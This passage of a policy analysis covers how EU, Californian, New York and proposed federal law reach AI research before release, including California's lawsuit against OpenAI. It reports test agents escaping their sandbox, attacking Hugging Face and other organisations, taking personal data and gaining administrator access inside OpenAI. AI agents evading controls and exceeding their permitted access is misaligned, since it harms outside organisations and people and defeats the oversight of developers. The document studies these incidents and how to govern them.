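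Outside inspectors have mostly arrived later. OpenAI announced its August pause before METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident, so the published report can't have caused the pause. OpenAI may still have learned something from the investigators in private. The November agreements could bring outsiders in earlier, since Apollo and METR will study training and Goodfire will monitor it. The reported terms do not let any of the three stop a run. They can warn managers or publish a criticism, but the managers decide what to do. Transluce's intended second assessment would at least examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

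Neither kind of channel has done much to address ethics. The assessors' published assignments cover alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities, but not consent, labour or bias. The petition on pacing came closer to the question of what companies should build, but its signatories wanted more time for safety research.

Model architecture is especially hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic excludes it from METR's access because it fears leaks, and OpenAI can withhold intellectual property from Apollo. The companies have a legitimate commercial reason, since a good design is among the easiest secrets for a rival to use. But architecture also helps determine whether people can read a model's reasoning, and developers choose it before training begins. Outside evaluators may therefore learn that a model is harder to monitor only after the company has trained it, unless an employee is allowed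 to warn them.

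## Laws that treat research differently from release

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Governments can impose oversight without a company's consent, but their AI laws have mostly regulated products on the market rather than the research behind them. A law that exempts research creates some of the insulation, because a company can truthfully say that nobody was required to consider ethics or safety before release.

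### The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Two paragraphs of Article 2 exempt research, one permanently and the other temporarily.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's model for simulating proteins stays exempt as long as nobody uses it for anything but research. The word "sole" excludes most frontier models, because a company that intends to sell a model has another purpose for it. But OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher. If a company built one only for its own laboratory, its lawyers could argue that Article 2(6) exempted the system permanently, however dangerous it was. A regulator could reply that developing commercial products isn't scientific research. The Act doesn't define "scientific research",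 which leaves room for the boundary-work that Gieryn described.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until the developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, even free of charge. Putting a system into service can include the developer's own use of it, which suggests that some internal deployment ends the exemption. However, a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

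If engineers use an unreleased model to write training code for its successor, their company could call this a purely internal process, while a regulator could argue that the code is essential to the next product. Pistillo's memorandum on internal deployment gives arguments for both readings.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a high-risk system this way, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer must submit a plan to a national authority and have it approved. The developer also generally needs participants' informed consent, and the test may normally last no more than six months. These requirements do not apply when a developer tries the software on last year's applications in its own laboratory.

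The exception for real-world testing does not clearly cover accidents. OpenAI intended to isolate the July test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that it never conducted a real-world test, even though the attack harmed another company. Article 2(8) still requires researchers to obey other EU law, including data protection law.

### What EU duties reach before release

Since August 2025 the Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, secure them against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks, including risks from the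 models' development. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

These duties are hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release. The most natural reading is that they apply to a model the company places on the market and then cover that model's whole life. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this life begins at the start of the main pre-training run, and the company's later training counts as part of the same model. A new reinforcement learning run on a model already on sale would therefore be covered. A model that a company trains from scratch, uses internally and never sells might not be covered at all.

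The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to test models at chosen points during development, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment can require a company to stop training a model, and it applies earlier in development than most of the companies' own frameworks. But each company decides which risks are acceptable, and its full safety report on a model is due only around the time of release.

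EU law also deals with ethics during training, which the frontier safety frameworks almost entirely omit. A writer can bar companies from collecting her work for commercial training by reserving her rights, but if she doesn't, they generally don't need her consent. The published summary gives her some idea of where the training data came from.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to announce a request for documents, so outsiders may not hear of an investigation until it ends in a penalty. A recall has no effect on a model that only the company's own staff use.

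### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates more of what AI companies do internally than its reputation as a transparency law suggests. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if it never releases the model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

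As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It gives companies less time to report incidents and imposes higher fines for repeated violations.

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
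| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. It is one of the three that recent proposals in Congress would override.

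None of these states requires a company to get permission before training a model. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, who sponsored its replacement, SB 53, softened it to overcome industry resistance.

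The July attack exposed a gap in SB 53, which may not have required OpenAI to report it to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no such duty, because incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm and the law excludes safety evaluations. That is slightly too generous to OpenAI, because the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes such deception only in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk. Reports required by the law go to a state emergency office, not to the public.

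SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection might not have helped Balesni, because Redwood Research, where he discussed limits on unreadable reasoning, is not among the permitted recipients.

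SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim and described the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework as ambiguous. Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

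### Whether research should be exempt

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. This reflects Polanyi's argument that officials can't know in advance which experiments will prove valuable. Research exemptions also spare small laboratories paperwork they can't afford. And many harms occur only when someone uses a system. For example, a hiring program can't reject applicants until an employer runs it.

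Safety research also needs some freedom from safeguard requirements. To find out how well a model could hack, OpenAI had to switch off the filters that normally make it refuse. A law requiring every safeguard at every stage would have prevented the test and left the company knowing less about what its model could do.

The argument about small laboratories supports a size threshold better than it supports exempting everyone's research. Take a university with 1,000 modern chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so the time needed to reach California's threshold is

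10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years.

Reaching the EU's threshold would take about nine and a half months of uninterrupted use. Lawmakers can therefore regulate frontier training without affecting most academic research. A revenue threshold works less well, because a company could raise billions from investors and train an extremely capable model without selling anything. Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 would close this gap by also covering developers of very large models if they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

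If it is wrong to train a model on people's writing without asking, or to underpay those who label the data, the wrong is done before anyone uses the model. The claim that harm arises only in use was therefore always doubtful for ethics. For safety, it was a reasonable approximation while models in a laboratory could do little but produce text, but agents that can run code and find unknown security flaws may harm strangers during a test. Freedom of inquiry does not usually extend to experiments that endanger others, and the recombinant DNA guidelines applied this limit fifty years ago. Regulators could do the same for AI research and ask for containment in proportion to the danger, whatever the experiment is meant to discover.

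### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is almost entirely about what happened before release. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither written for AI, and does not cite SB 53. General laws help the state here because they don't exempt research.

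California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant supervision, while deliberately leaving out or removing the protections it puts on released models. It also alleges that OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. To support this claim, the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

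Other companies could avoid the claim about misleading statements more easily than the nuisance claim, because they could promise less. The nuisance claim would apply even to a developer that had never made any promises, so it could do more to change how companies test.

Bonta blames the attack on an "internal culture" at OpenAI that, he alleges, valued growth and fast development more than safety. The complaint's introduction supports this with several allegations:

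- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the danger was not news to it.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It broke its own internal policies, and pressed on with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
- It learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

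"Ignored or missed" covers two possibilities. Managers overrode safety concerns if the state can prove they knew the safeguards were too weak and went ahead to save time, but the case is closer to insulation if the warning signs never reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests. Internal records would be needed to tell which happened.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes the others sound comparable. The cases could range from an agent that opened a forbidden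 web page to one that broke into a company.

Some of the other incidents were serious if the state's account is accurate. Agents took data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists incidents at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI itself, including the one that stores its passwords. Some of the agents that entered other organisations reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Testing can therefore harm the privacy of people who have never used the company's products.

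The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up and of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

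OpenAI's main defence is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own systems. The company also says, in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have found that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have, so OpenAI's complaint about whom California chose to sue is fair. But it is a weak answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because each laboratory should expect a problem that all of them have noticed. The repairs are evidence that OpenAI took the attack seriously afterwards.

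California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it gained through those practices, give up profits, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who received a misleading assurance. A court order about monitoring and containment would probably matter more than either sum, because it would regulate testing directly and someone outside the company could enforce it.

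Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who spoke to Myrow, sees a second benefit in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery could make internal emails from before July public, though a settlement before trial might keep them private. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a few days after filing the lawsuit. No court has ruled on any of them.

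Other governments are looking into the same attack. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. In August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over the company's alleged lack of oversight (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). These inquiries began only after an experiment had gone wrong. The threat of such inquiries may make developers more careful, but it gives nobody outside a company a say in whether an experiment begins.

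### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. All three could cover training and internal deployment as well as release, so on paper the accord applies earlier in development than many product laws do.

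The accord is also voluntary, so a company that kept its auditor away from its training runs would break a promise but not the law. OpenAI already had a board committee and outside assessors, but the accord could prompt companies that lacked them to catch up. It might also weaken the case for legislation if members of Congress take it as proof that the industry can supervise itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its rivals

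In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly offering members of Congress a draft AI bill. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, so attributing the draft to Anthropic doesn't require relying on the critics who published extracts. A spokesperson said the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The draft is early and private, and could change substantially.

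Developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay them directly, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The procedure for stopping a model would run as follows:

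1. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger reports it to the department within 72 hours. The danger must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
3. The department has to prove its case without any deference to its expertise, and show that nothing less restrictive would work, as Wiblin describes.
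4. An order expires after 45 days unless the department proves the whole case again.

News reports mostly describe a power to block release or use. Critics who read the text, including Wiblin, think the power also covers training. If they are right, the draft would let a court stop a training run, which no existing American AI law explicitly provides for. But danger from research is rarely imminent while a decision is still easy to change. Before pre-training starts, nobody can say when or how a model might kill 50 people, and by the time someone can, the company may have finished the model. The 45 days are also only slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay of its own next model.

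The draft would also remove other safeguards. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and the law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That would replace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Another clause mentions state orders and court decrees that halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep the power to halt a model. If Anthropic connected the two, a California judge might be unable to stop a dangerous training run, though a claim for damage already done might survive.

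Anthropic has a defensible reason to make federal intervention difficult. In June the government used export controls to make the company suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and some officials in the Trump administration are openly hostile to it. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought that someone who cares about safety might sensibly limit powers that a president could abuse. He also warned that without government licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

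Distrust of the president doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general also petition the Washington court, which would keep a judge in control without leaving everything to one department. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws, but by Wiblin's account it has so far offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown switches. In June, it had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a rigorous federal one. If the draft is weaker than state law on internal use, as the New York politician Alex Bores argues, it doesn't meet the standard Anthropic set in June.

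A bipartisan draft from the same month, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but not how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, licensed auditors with full access to staff, records and systems would check the largest developers every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If Congress funded this system and renewed it after three years, it would scrutinize research more closely than any state now does. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would be harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

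The draft's sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Bullock considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft, mainly because it would give regulators more power to write detailed rules and to order an emergency shutdown. All these proposals define the danger as mass casualties or enormous damage, so none would give a regulator grounds to question a training run over consent, labour or bias.
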